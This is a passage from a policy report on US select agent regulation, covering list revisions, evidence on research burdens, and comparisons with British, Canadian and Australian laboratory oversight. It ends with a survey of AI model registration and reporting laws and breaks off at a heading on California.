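Anyone can suggest a change during a review, but APHIS does not propose one until its committee of federal experts recommends it. In 2020 two commenters asked APHIS to remove a type of *Ralstonia solanacearum*, a bacterium that causes wilt in potatoes, from the list. APHIS declined because the committee had not recommended it. A laboratory that wants only a single strain excluded can apply at any time.

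CDC evidently does not decide by counting the comments on each side, since it went against the majority on both Nipah and the botulinum bacteria. Specific evidence or a practical difficulty seems to matter more. But good arguments for removal can still fail. Six commenters wanted CDC to delist the bacterium that causes Q fever, for much the same reasons as for *Brucella*: the listing held back livestock vaccines, and many infections cause no symptoms. CDC kept it on the list, citing the legal criteria in general terms.

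Formally, the same criteria and procedure apply to adding and removing an agent, and ordinary additions can be slow too. CDC listed the SARS virus only in 2012, nine years after the outbreak. It added the Lujo and Chapare viruses at the same time. Akst's *Cranking Up Biosecurity* reported concern that the changes could hamper research.

In practice, an agency can more easily use the emergency route to add an agent than to remove one. It can plausibly argue that a dangerous new virus cannot wait for public comment, but it would struggle to say the same about a delayed cattle vaccine. Officials also have more to fear from removing an agent that someone later misuses than from keeping one whose listing slows research. The list probably grows more easily than it shrinks, though it is hard to be sure with so few cases.

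### Names, sequences and functions

Most entries on the list are names, which are easy to apply when a laboratory knows what it has. But someone could build or alter an organism so that it was dangerous but matched no listed name. The law could instead define agents by sequence, covering anything whose genetic code or chemical structure fits a stated pattern, or by function, covering anything able to cause a certain kind of harm.

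The current list already has some entries defined by sequence and some defined at least partly by function. The conotoxin entry gives a short amino acid sequence with seven variable positions and covers every conotoxin that matches it. The chimeric virus entry is partly functional because it depends on what the inserted genes do. CDC needed this entry because the rules had previously covered only genetic material that could produce an infectious listed virus, usually most of the genome, and so did not cover a single gene on its own.

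A functional definition could catch organisms that nobody has seen before, but a laboratory must know what its material does before it can tell whether the law applies, and finding out might mean making the dangerous version. Predicting the danger from the genetic sequence would avoid this. In its 2010 report *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents*, the National Research Council concluded that such prediction was not feasible then and would not be in the foreseeable future. It thought sequences could help with the more modest task of deciding whether an unfamiliar organism belongs to a species already on the list.

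AI has since made it riskier to rely on resemblance between sequences. Companies that synthesize DNA check each order against known dangerous sequences. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI design tools could rewrite the sequences of toxins and viral proteins so that screening software missed many of them. After updates, the software caught about 97% of the designs that computer analysis rated most likely to work, but the team did not produce the proteins. A single protein is also much simpler than a pathogen, so the result is weak evidence about whether anyone could design a dangerous virus this way.

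Two commenters on the 2024 proposal wanted CDC to move in this direction. One asked it to consider regulating pieces of genetic material that could be used to create select agents. CDC acknowledged that dangerous agents were becoming easier to synthesise and promised to look further at the risk. The other said that a list could no longer deal with engineered and unknown threats, and asked for a programme based on tiers of risk. CDC replied that the law requires it to keep a list, though it might consider more tiers at the next review. This reply only partly answers the comment, because a list can include things defined by what they do, as the chimeric virus entry shows.

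## Studies of the effect on research

The 2002 law required officials to keep select agents available for legitimate research. The complaints about *Brucella* suggest that they did not always do so, but those complaints concern a single group of bacteria. In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act* (2010), Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University looked for wider harm to research. *Optimizing the Nation's Investment in Academic Research* (2016), the National Academies' review of the rules that universities face, calls their paper the most comprehensive study of the question.

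### Anthrax and Ebola papers before and after 2002

Dias and colleagues compared the scientific literature on two select agents, the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus, before and after 2002. They counted the papers published each year and their authors, and measured how quickly new authors appeared. They also used shared authorship to map which organisations worked together. For comparison, they examined papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent. If anthrax and Ebola research had changed after 2002 while *Klebsiella* research had not, the new laws would be a plausible cause.

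The field grew by most of these measures, with more papers, more authors, more newcomers and more organisations working together. According to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010), there was neither the mass departure of scientists nor the control by a few "gatekeeper" institutions that some people had predicted, and the US Army became much more collaborative.

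Two measures got worse. Turnover increased among anthrax and Ebola authors but not among *Klebsiella* authors. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, suggested that some of those who left may have been graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees. The more striking change was a fall in the number of papers produced per million dollars of research funding.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
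|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The study became known for finding that select agent research had come to cost two to five times as much. But *Klebsiella* papers, which no select agent rule covered, also became more expensive. Adjusted for that general increase, costs rose about 3.7-fold for anthrax and only 1.5-fold for Ebola. Dias and colleagues acknowledged that their funding data were uncertain, so the adjusted figures are also rough.

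### Whether the rules raised the cost

Increased funding could instead explain a fall in papers per dollar. According to The Scientist's *Bioterrorism Research*, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases had $270 million for bioterrorism research in the 2002 fiscal year, and Congress authorised between $1.5 billion and $1.75 billion for 2003, roughly a sixfold increase. If funding for a pathogen rises sixfold and scientists publish twice as many papers in response, the number of papers per dollar falls by two-thirds, even if no rule has changed.

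Research output would be slow to catch up because a new group has to equip a laboratory, hire people and finish its experiments before it can publish. A study that appeared in 2010 could count only the first few years of results.

The kind of research probably changed too. After the anthrax letters, the government wanted vaccines and drugs, and developing these often requires animal tests in high-containment laboratories. Such a test may cost far more than a bench experiment yet lead to only one paper. Morse pointed out that Dias and colleagues had not accounted for the nature of the research, the price of laboratory animals or the cost of containment. He also noted that universities increasingly expected scientists to pay their own salaries from grants. Morse worked for CDC and had helped design the original 1996 scheme, so he had some stake in defending it, but his objections are sound.

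The comparison with *Klebsiella* helps rule out some other possible causes. General inflation in research costs, for example, should also show up in the figures for *Klebsiella* research. The comparison cannot rule out causes that affected research on anthrax and Ebola but not *Klebsiella*, such as the surge in biodefence money and the cost of high containment. A pathogen that needs high containment but is not on the list, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, would be a better comparison, though it still wouldn't account for the funding surge.

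The difference between anthrax and Ebola is also hard to explain by regulation alone, since both were under the same rules. Ebola laboratories already had the strictest containment, so the new rules may have added less to their costs. Anthrax may also have attracted more of the new funding because it was the organism sent in the letters. The published figures fit either explanation.

The National Academies nonetheless presented the increase in cost as a result of the regulations. They also cited a comparison of two anthrax strains, which found significantly more papers on the strain outside the rules. The comparison is weak evidence of harm, because scientists would presumably publish more on a safer and cheaper strain anyway, and the rules exclude weakened strains partly to encourage scientists to use them.

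The rules very probably raised costs, because scientists could name the guards, cameras and paperwork they were paying for, but the fivefold figure does not measure the increase.

### Work with foreign laboratories

Dias and colleagues found that American and foreign scientists wrote more papers together on Ebola after 2002. Joint papers on anthrax declined in research that did not need live, virulent bacteria. American scientists also stopped working with some foreign institutions and worked more closely with others.

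Grant, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, reported more simply that American laboratories were collaborating less with foreign ones on anthrax or Ebola. The paper by Dias and colleagues does not support this for Ebola. Registration is also hard to blame for the decline in anthrax papers, because the rules largely did not cover research without live, virulent bacteria. Scientists may have become more cautious about anything to do with anthrax, or export controls may have hindered them. Morse noted that Dias and colleagues did not establish whether export licences were a significant factor.

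A count of joint papers also may not reflect delays. In telephone interviews for the study, scientists said their partnerships had survived but their joint work had become much slower because of limits on moving organisms and entering laboratories. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, told Grant about a soldier who had died in Afghanistan of Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever. A German institute had studied the case, and Hensley's laboratory had spent nine months trying to get a sample of the virus. By then other countries had passed strict laws of their own, so American rules were only part of the problem.

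### What scientists said in surveys

Morse summarised three surveys. In 2004 and 2005, Sandia National Laboratories found that just over a fifth of select agent researchers thought the rules were affecting their ability to collaborate, and about 40% said they had spent research money on required security upgrades. In a 2006 study, the Stimson Center, a think tank, collected complaints about cost, bureaucracy and the tedium of inventories. In a later survey by Sutton, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the agents should be regulated, and respondents rated the FBI check the most effective part of the rules.

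These results are compatible, since a scientist can want dangerous pathogens regulated and still resent counting vials. But they are hard to generalise from, because Morse gives no sample sizes or response rates, and surveys of people who still work with select agents leave out those who left because of the rules.

Some interviewees described the burden in stronger terms. Martin Hugh-Jones, an anthrax specialist at Louisiana State University, told Grant that it was "getting grossly impossible to do meaningful research". The number of anthrax papers was rising at the time, so this can't have been true of the field as a whole, though it may well have been true for laboratories without staff to handle the paperwork.

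Hensley reports that in 1998 she got clearance for the Army's highest-containment laboratory in about a month. By 2010, new staff waited six to nine months to enter even the lower-containment laboratory where they trained. But the Army added its own requirements, including psychological and medical tests. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* also notes that government agencies have imposed stricter rules than the select agent regulations. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *USAMRIID Suspends Select Agent Research*, Hensley's institute stopped all its select agent research in February 2009 to make a new inventory, after officials found problems in its accounting for samples. A university that followed only the federal rules would have faced fewer delays.

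### Destroyed collections

A laboratory that had old cultures and did not want to register could transfer them to a registered laboratory or destroy them. The microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and Michael Imperiale surveyed colleagues across the country and documented 13 cases in which scientists had destroyed viruses, bacteria or fungi. Imperiale told KUNC (*Curbs on Pathogens Pose Dilemma for Scientists*, 2011) that the survey could not show how common this was and that the count might be an underestimate.

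Anne Vidaver, a plant pathologist at the University of Nebraska, had spent a few years studying *Rathayibacter toxicus*, a bacterium that makes grass poisonous to sheep. After the government listed it, she would have needed background checks and other new security measures to keep her cultures. She could not get the money for these, so she destroyed the cultures. A government laboratory in Maryland had duplicates, but Vidaver said she knew of colleagues who had destroyed samples that existed nowhere else.

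CDC told the broadcaster that it helped scientists find places that could legally keep their microbes and had often helped pay for shipping. Casadevall replied that the procedure took more time than most doctors and researchers had. A hospital would have to find a registered laboratory that wanted the sample, arrange special transport and complete the forms within the seven-day limit, which is much harder than destroying the sample.

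The National Academies concluded that many irreplaceable samples had been lost. Thirteen episodes are too few to establish that, and Morse pointed out that nobody knows how many collections had already disappeared for lack of funding before the rules existed. Hospital laboratories routinely destroy new samples, so research collections have few recent ones. This was the Academies' other concern, and it may matter more in the long run because microbes keep evolving. A vaccine that works against a strain from the 1980s may work less well against a current one.

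Destroying cultures can also improve safety. A scientist who sterilises an unwanted tube of plague removes a hazard that might otherwise be forgotten in a freezer for decades, like the smallpox vials in Maryland. The damage comes from losing unique strains, and a quick, free collection service could prevent much of it.

### Fear of prosecution

In January 2003, as the new rules were coming into force, Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported 30 vials of plague bacteria missing. The FBI investigated, and prosecutors brought 69 charges against him. That December a jury convicted him on 47 of them, and he was sentenced to two years in prison. Most of the convictions concerned money from research contracts, and three concerned a shipment of plague samples to Tanzania. The jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI about the vials.

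Butler's colleagues could see that his troubles began when he reported missing material, which is what a regulator wants people to do. He did not go to prison for an honest mistake in a registration form, however. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* described fear among prominent scientists after the first prosecutions under the new laws.

After the case ended, many of the investigators in Sutton's survey still worried that an accidental violation would damage their careers. Officials refer only a handful of entities a year for civil penalties, so the fear seems out of proportion to the risk. Heavy maximum penalties can apparently discourage careful people even when officials rarely impose them. No study has estimated how many scientists left the field for this reason.

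### Fewer registered laboratories

The number of registered entities fell from 291 at the end of 2015 to 230 at the end of 2024, a drop of 21%. Over those ten years, 105 entities withdrew. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, approved transfers of agents also halved, from 463 in 2015 to 231 in 2024.

Withdrawals fell from 27 in 2015 to 16 in 2016 and three in 2024. The small number of laboratories joining may be more worrying. If officials revoked no registrations in the nine years after 2015, the totals imply that only about 17 laboratories joined in that time, seven of them in 2024. Laboratories that never apply do not appear in the statistics, so counting only withdrawals would understate any deterrent effect.

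The reasons laboratories gave for leaving do not show whether the rules made them leave. Those that left in 2015 and 2016 cited a change in research focus, a transfer of the work to another institution or a wish to reduce paperwork. The three that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents. But a scientist may change focus because of the paperwork. Funding could again explain the departures instead, since the National Academies reported that biodefence funding had been flat and that the National Institutes of Health had stopped funding its regional biodefence research centres in 2014.

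Some of the decline could be useful consolidation, with the same work going on in fewer and better-run places. Morse reports more than 400 registered facilities and 13,171 approved people at the end of 2012. If those counts are comparable with the later ones, the number of facilities had fallen by more than 40% by the end of 2024 and the number of people by about a third. Consolidation alone would have moved people between laboratories without reducing the total so much, so the field seems mostly to have shrunk.

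Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018), in *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, interviewed researchers, safety staff, company experts and public health officials about why their institutions had given up select agent registration. For many, the cost of maintaining security was a major factor. Some drug companies closed their own select agent laboratories and hired contract research organisations that already had the staff and equipment, which is a useful kind of consolidation. But interviewees at universities that had given up their registrations said they were unlikely to start again, even for a scientist who wanted to do the work. Several universities had hired few or no select agent researchers in recent years, although they were still hiring people to study tuberculosis, which also requires high containment. This is some evidence that the select agent rules, and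 not just the cost of high containment, affected hiring.

Berger and colleagues wanted to identify the kinds of cost that officials should consider, so they did not measure how common each one was. Their study appears to be the only one since 2015 on how the American rules affect research. The comparison by Dias and colleagues predates both the Tier 1 rules and the 2017 rules on how agents are killed, and nobody seems to have repeated it. The French paper *Bacillus anthracis, “la maladie du charbon”, Toxins, and Institut Pasteur* was still calling for an evaluation of how such rules had affected anthrax research.

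### Which requirements were the most costly

The interviews by Berger and colleagues make it possible to separate the burdens, at least roughly.

| Requirement | Reported cost or delay | Reported response |
|---|---|---|
| Locks, alarms and barriers | Upkeep costs about as much as the original equipment | Public health and veterinary laboratories left; some companies outsourced |
| Personnel checks | One to a few months for US citizens, longer for foreigners; sometimes over $2,000 a person for Tier 1 | Fewer staff with access and fewer visiting scientists |
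| Proof that agents are dead | About $100,000 to several million dollars | Laboratories took the money from research budgets |
| Records and approvals | Up to a quarter of one researcher's time | Some scientists moved to unlisted pathogens |

The personnel rules particularly harmed laboratories that do different kinds of work in the same rooms. A university can keep its plague research in one suite and clear only the people who work there, but a veterinary diagnostic laboratory may test for many diseases in the same rooms, so it would have to clear nearly everyone. One such laboratory often employed the spouses of foreign students as technicians, and the long wait for their clearance contributed to its decision not to register.

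Paperwork slowed researchers' careers as well as their experiments. Berger and colleagues report that graduate degrees involving select agents take one to two years longer than average. When officials listed the SARS virus in 2012, many scientists closed their research programmes on it and turned to unlisted pathogens. SARS had not caused an outbreak for years by then, so some might have moved on anyway. But one researcher who had worked with select agents before said she left mainly to avoid the administrative work.

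Some of the burden came from how officials and institutions applied the rules. The 2017 rules on inactivating pathogens set no numerical standard, and the guidance was to make the remaining risk "as low as realistically possible". University safety committees did not know what inspectors would accept, so some set extremely strict standards or hesitated to approve any method. Nearly a year later, several virus laboratories were still waiting for approval.

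Inventories caused similar confusion. Elizabeth Casman, one of the Carnegie Mellon researchers, told Grant that scientists had to record precise volumes even when moving drops between containers. In October 2015 a federal committee that had consulted the affected laboratories noted that the rules required exact quantities only for toxins. Thawing a frozen sample to measure it can destroy the sample. According to the National Academies, the committee recommended that laboratories continue to account for each vial or plate but not for the amount inside. It also wanted inspectors to be more consistent. Executive Order 13546, in the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, had warned in 2010 that poorly coordinated oversight and inspections could discourage research.

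Registration itself was therefore probably one of the smaller burdens. Telling the government which agents a laboratory holds, and where, takes much less effort than guarding them or vetting everyone who has access to them. The main direct burden of registration was waiting for approval whenever something changed. Much of the other paperwork documented compliance with the security, training and health rules.

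Unregistered veterinary laboratories suggest roughly what a lighter scheme might do, because their exemption leaves them with little more than reporting duties. Berger and colleagues found that some had still stopped testing for select agents because of the time involved, fear of penalties for paperwork mistakes, and worries about liability. A model registry that required only filings could have a similar effect on small developers if the penalties for honest errors were severe.

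## Comparison with Britain, Canada and Australia

The American record alone cannot show whether a different kind of scheme would have burdened research less or caught more accidents. Britain and Canada regulate almost every pathogen that can make people ill, with stricter requirements for laboratories that handle the more dangerous ones. Australia, like the United States, regulates a short list of agents that terrorists might want.

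| | United States | Britain | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers coverage | A listed agent or toxin | Hazard Groups 2 to 4; specified animal pathogens; a separate security list | Risk Groups 2 to 4 and certain toxins | One of 20 listed agents |
| Regulator | CDC and APHIS | Health and Safety Executive; counter-terrorism police for security | Public Health Agency of Canada | Australian Centre for Disease Control |
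| Permission before work | Certificate | Notice and acknowledgement; licence for animal pathogens | Licence | None; registration follows within two business days |
| Inspections | 196 for 230 entities in 2024 | At least yearly at top containment, otherwise by risk | Every high-risk site each licence term; about 6% of the rest a year | Routine monitoring |
| Incident data | Releases, losses and thefts of listed agents | No national statistics comparable to Canada's | Exposures to any regulated pathogen | Reports on listed agents |
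| Revision | Formal rule, with a review due every two years | New editions of an approved list | Assessment of each pathogen's characteristics | Minister's decision, with no fixed interval |

### Britain's system of advance notice

Britain began regulating laboratories that handle pathogens after a smallpox outbreak in 1978. It gave the job to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in general. In its 2017 report, GAO noted that HSE owns none of the laboratories it oversees, so it avoids the conflict of interest that CDC and APHIS have.

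British officials sort disease agents into four hazard groups, with the least dangerous in Group 1. Under *The Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations 2002*, employers must notify the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) at least 20 working days before first using an agent from Groups 2 to 4 at a site, and must wait for an acknowledgement. Employers must give fresh notice of later uses that involve a Group 3 or 4 agent, or the bacteria that cause whooping cough, diphtheria or meningococcal disease. According to HSE's *CBA1*, the guidance for the notification form, they must also give notice before sending or receiving Group 4 agents.

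Callaghan (2007), in *A Review of the Regulatory Framework for Handling Animal Pathogens*, described Britain's notification system as a permission system in practice, since nobody may start work until the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) replies. Even so, acknowledging a notice takes much less work than certifying a laboratory. HSE relies more on later inspections, after which inspectors can order an employer to improve or stop the work. They visit the highest-containment laboratories at least once a year. At the next level down, they choose sites by risk, considering which pathogens a laboratory has, how it uses them and what harm an accident could cause.

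HSE leaves security to police advisers working with the National Counter Terrorism Security Office, who enforce a 2001 anti-terrorism law covering a shorter list of pathogens. The advisers inspect less often than HSE and have no set schedule. Because they handle security, HSE's inspectors can concentrate on safety, which some of GAO's experts thought American inspectors had neglected.

HSE can prosecute employers who fail to notify it. Gordons LLP's *Two companies fined for failure to notify HSE* (2025) reports fines of £52,000 and £35,000 for companies that repeatedly worked with high-hazard organisms without notifying it. These fines are close to a typical American settlement. HSE cannot prosecute or fine other government bodies, which is also a gap in the American scheme.

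The hazard groups also make it easier to relax the rules for a pathogen. HSE's July 2021 edition of *The Approved List of biological agents* made one change, placing the COVID-19 virus in Group 3. A later edition moved the virus down to Group 2, which reduced the duties without ending them. By contrast, when American officials removed *Brucella* from their list, laboratories no longer had to report exposures to the programme.

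### The Pirbright outbreak

In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease broke out among cattle in Surrey. Investigators concluded that the virus had probably escaped through the drains at nearby Pirbright, where the Institute for Animal Health, the vaccine manufacturer Merial and a small company called Stabilitech all worked with it. The outbreak cost more than £100 million, according to early estimates.

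Defra, the environment and farming department, regulated the site's containment of the virus, rather than HSE, because foot-and-mouth is an animal disease. It licensed and inspected the institute and was also one of its main customers. It spent £6.24 million on research there in 2006/07 and had committed £67 million towards rebuilding the site.

One Defra official inspected every laboratory in England that held the most dangerous animal pathogens. When Merial asked Defra in 2004 about plans to replace part of the drains, an official replied that it was beyond their competence to comment on the specification. Callaghan concluded that an independent regulator with the right expertise would at least have checked that the drains worked.

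Defra's only sanction was to withdraw a licence. Despite its concerns about the institute's biosecurity, Defra kept renewing the institute's licence, though for shorter periods than the usual five years. Local authorities could prosecute, but Callaghan knew of no case in which they had. Defra was unlikely to close a laboratory it needed for its own disease control, so in practice it had little power over the institute.

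Pirbright therefore failed under a licensing system that was formally stricter than HSE's notices. Callaghan thought licensing could even do harm by leading operators to assume the regulator had accepted responsibility for safety. He recommended replacing it with risk assessments that laboratories would write and HSE would examine. In the Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills' *Minutes of Evidence*, an MP asked whether laboratories would then make their own decisions and simply inform HSE. Callaghan answered that HSE would assess what they sent and could ask for more.

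His panel was not entirely neutral about who should take over. Callaghan had chaired the Health and Safety Commission, which set HSE's enforcement policy, until September 2007, and the head of HSE's pathogen unit sat on the panel. But the criticism of Defra has independent support. The *Sixth Report* of the Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills quotes a separate review of the outbreak that found Defra's regime "insufficiently robust given the level of risks on the site".

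HSE took over inspection and enforcement in April 2008, eight months after the outbreak. The UK Government let work with live animal viruses resume across the rest of Pirbright only as HSE inspected each area. Callaghan had also wanted one legal framework for human and animal pathogens by the end of 2008. HSE's *Background on the regulation of specified animal pathogens* explains that this proved impossible because the rules rest on two Acts and involve devolved powers. According to GAO, Defra passed licensing to HSE in 2015 but kept responsibility for policy.

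### Canada's licences and exposure data

During the SARS outbreak of 2003, Canadian officials could not work out which laboratories had samples of the virus, because no law required laboratories to tell them. Since December 2015, Canada has required a licence to handle pathogens in Risk Groups 2 to 4, which are similar to Britain's hazard groups. GAO reported that the requirement covers thousands of pathogens, compared with the 66 agents and toxins then on the American list. Coverage depends on a pathogen's characteristics, so officials don't have to add a new virus to a list before the rules apply to it, whereas the United States took nine years to list the SARS virus.

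Canadian licences last one year for Group 4 pathogens, generally three for Group 3 and five for Group 2. Inspectors visit every Group 3 and 4 site at least once in each licence term. Staff who handle pathogens on a security list also need a clearance. The regulator, the Public Health Agency of Canada, belongs to the same department as some of the laboratories it licenses, so it is less independent than Britain's HSE.

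Licensed laboratories in Canada must report exposures to any regulated pathogen. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 71 confirmed exposures that year, affecting 132 people. One person had a confirmed infection and two had suspected infections. With 1,052 active licences, the rate was 67.5 exposures per 1,000 licences.

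| Sector, 2024 | Licences | Confirmed exposures | Exposures per 1,000 licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | 523 | 6 | 11.5 |
| Universities | 221 | 24 | 108.6 |
| Hospitals | 166 | 26 | 156.6 |
| Government public health laboratories | 42 | 11 | 261.9 |

American data cannot be broken down this way, partly because the number of unregistered laboratories is unknown. Canada had about one confirmed exposure for every six hospital licences. Many exposures happened when staff examined cultures on an open bench without knowing that the cultures contained a dangerous pathogen, which also happens in American hospitals.

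A licence is still a crude denominator, like a registered entity in the American figures. Tran and colleagues had no workforce figures and could not estimate how many exposures went unreported. The low rate for companies could mean that they are safer, smaller or less willing to report.

The trend over time is also hard to interpret. The rate rose by 77% from 2022 to 2024, but the 2024 rate was not significantly above the average for 2016 to 2023. Tran and colleagues suggest that the rate rose because laboratories had returned to normal work after the pandemic and become more familiar with reporting. The typical reporting delay had fallen from 16 days in 2016 to five, but mostly before 2019. The true count for 2024 is probably somewhat higher, because the data exclude anything reported after January 10, 2025, and in every earlier year at least one report had arrived more than four months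 late.

The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Evaluation of the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act and Regulations Framework* (2022) makes stronger claims about what the law had achieved. It concludes that the risk of accidental or deliberate release had fallen, although it also says it was too early to judge accidental releases. It argues more convincingly that a rise in reports need not mean failure, because the agency had been encouraging laboratories to report.

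Canadian law gives people another reason to report. Serious violations can bring up to ten years in prison, but prosecutors cannot use a person's report of an accidental release, infection or missing pathogen against them unless it was false or misleading. The American scheme, by contrast, has fined a university that reported its own unapproved experiments. The Canadian government has also announced amendments that would lower the reporting threshold to prevent underreporting.

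### Australia's two-tier register

Australia built its scheme around security. A 2006 report for the country's governments found that existing rules covered safety but left security largely uncontrolled, according to the Australian Centre for Disease Control's *SSBA* (2026). Officials chose 22 of about 200 agents they assessed, based on how interested terrorists or criminals were in each one, how much harm it could do and how feasible it would be to use. The University of New England's *Security Sensitive Biological Agents (SSBAs)* records that the rules for the more dangerous tier took effect in January 2009 and the remaining rules a year later.

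A laboratory must register within two business days of starting to handle a listed agent, according to the Australian Centre for Disease Control's *Security Sensitive Biological Agents (SSBA) Regulatory Scheme*. The government may therefore learn about the work only after it has begun. The scheme is closer to a register than to a licence, although laboratories must still meet standards for storage, transport and access, and inspectors check that they do.

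Australia regulates much smaller amounts of some toxins than the United States does. Its threshold for ricin is 5 mg, compared with 1,000 mg in the United States. Both governments worry about ricin as a weapon, so the 200-fold gap suggests that these limits depend heavily on judgement.

Australia's health minister can change the list without formal rule-making. The Australian Centre for Disease Control says the first comprehensive review, completed in 2016, recommended removing the bacteria that cause typhoid and cholera. The minister agreed on March 9, and the new list took effect five days later. It was still in force in January 2026, almost ten years later. The law apparently lets officials revise the list quickly but sets no deadline for doing so.

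One entry on Australia's list needs less revision because it covers any influenza virus that is highly pathogenic in its usual host, can infect people and has been involved in a human outbreak. The 2016 review considered only which agents belonged on the list. There appears to be no published official review of whether the scheme has made Australian laboratories more secure.

### Broad coverage or a short list

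GAO contrasted the American security list with the British and Canadian approach of regulating all hazardous pathogens with a focus on safety. Britain and Canada also have security lists, but the United States has no equivalent of their broader safety regulation. A high-containment laboratory that works only with an unlisted pathogen, such as West Nile virus, therefore falls outside the select agent programme.

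Canadian data suggest that a short list misses many exposures. In 2024, 57 of the 75 pathogens and toxins identified in exposures (76%) were not on Canada's security list. The one confirmed infection was with *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common bacterium. Many of these exposures were probably less dangerous than an exposure to anthrax, so a short list may still cover a large share of the serious risk.

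Broad coverage would also have made the Reedley laboratory easier to deal with. Britain puts HIV and tuberculosis in Group 3, so an operator who worked with them in Britain without telling HSE would probably have broken the law. A similar rule in California would have given officials a clear reason to act once they found the warehouse, though it would not have helped anyone find it.

The main drawback of a broad licensing scheme is that most laboratories are rarely inspected. Group 2 licences make up more than 90% of Canada's total, and the 2022 evaluation found that inspectors could reach only 6% of them a year, a rate at which visiting each laboratory once would take more than 16 years. For most holders, the Canadian scheme therefore works like a register that officials seldom check. Only the few that handle the most dangerous pathogens are inspected more closely. An AI registry with a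 low threshold would face the same problem unless it checked most entries only lightly.

British and Canadian officials told GAO that they don't compare vials with inventories at every inspection, because they haven't found strict inventory rules effective at reducing safety risks. They also said that good safety practice addresses many security problems. That is plausible for containment and training, but good safety practice would do less to stop a determined insider. Both countries still require security clearances for their most sensitive pathogens.

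These comparisons do not show which country's laboratories are safest. GAO described how other countries regulate laboratories but did not measure whether they had fewer accidents. American registered entities reported about 360 releases per 1,000 entities in 2024, more than five times Canada's overall exposure rate. But about half of the American reports were precautionary, whereas Canada excludes exposures that investigators rule out. Most Canadian licences are also for less dangerous work. The countries differ in their number of laboratories too. In 2017, Britain had 434 high-containment laboratories and Canada had 63.

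Britain and Canada adopted their schemes after disease outbreaks and the United States after terrorist attacks, so each scheme partly reflects what its government already feared. Differences in accident rates could come from those threats, from the kind of research each country does or from how willing its scientists are to report mistakes, rather than from the schemes themselves.

The comparison within Britain before 2008 is somewhat more useful, because HSE and Defra regulated laboratories in the same country at the same time. Callaghan found that laboratory staff understood HSE's rules better than Defra's and thought its inspections focused more on risk. HSE had 15 specialist inspectors for its pathogen work, while Defra's inspectors had to learn on the job. This supports giving inspection to an independent body with enough experts. But foot-and-mouth virus escapes from laboratories unusually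 easily, so a single outbreak cannot show how much safer HSE's approach was.

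## What AI registration and reporting laws have done so far

Governments can keep a record of AI models, of the companies that develop them, or only of what goes wrong. Schemes of all three kinds now exist, but most are very new.

| Scheme | Status in early December 2026 | What triggers it | Kind of scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting order of 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 | Training compute above 10^26 FLOP | Confidential reports on models |
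| EU AI Act | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | "Systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Registry of models |
| China's filing system | In force since August 2023 | Offering certain generative AI services to the public | Registry of services and their models; in practice a licence |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 FLOP; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Reporting law without a registry |
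| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Same as California | Registry of developers, plus reporting |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Starts in 2027 | Developing frontier models | Reporting and outside evaluation |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force since June 2026 | Criteria not public | Voluntary government access before release |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced in July 2026; still a bill | Size of the developer | Proposed reporting and audits |

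### Registers of models

The American government briefly had the beginnings of a confidential model registry. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told companies to report to the Commerce Department on any model they trained, or planned to train, with more than 10^26 FLOP. The reports had to cover the training, who held the weights, how the company protected them and the results of safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

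Select agent registration is based on an Act of Congress, so no president could end it that way. The compute threshold has outlasted the order. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the high thresholds in later state bills back to that threshold.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to the model registry that McKernon and colleagues designed. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model meeting the test for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The law presumes that a model meets the test if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. The Commission can also designate smaller models, and a developer can argue that its model should not count. The Commission must publish and update a list of these models while protecting trade secrets.

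This duty can arise before training has finished, which is much earlier than McKernon and colleagues would require. But the developer does not have to wait for approval, so the EU scheme is a register, not a licence. The notification duty began in August 2025. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Four months is too short to judge the Commission's enforcement, and developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

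China's filing system has a longer record. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. The company describes in its application where the training data came from and how it screens the model's output, and officials can test the model. The regulator publishes the names of accepted services and their providers. By the end of 2024 it had accepted 302 services, 238 of them that year, and local offices had registered another 105 applications built on models already on file.

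Chinese officials call this filing, but they can withhold acceptance from a company that has completed every form truthfully, so in practice it is a licence. The totals are large partly because the system covers services that reach the public, including many built on quite modest models. A company could use a far more capable model internally without filing it. The Chinese counts are therefore a poor guide to how many entries a registry of frontier models would have.

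### What California requires

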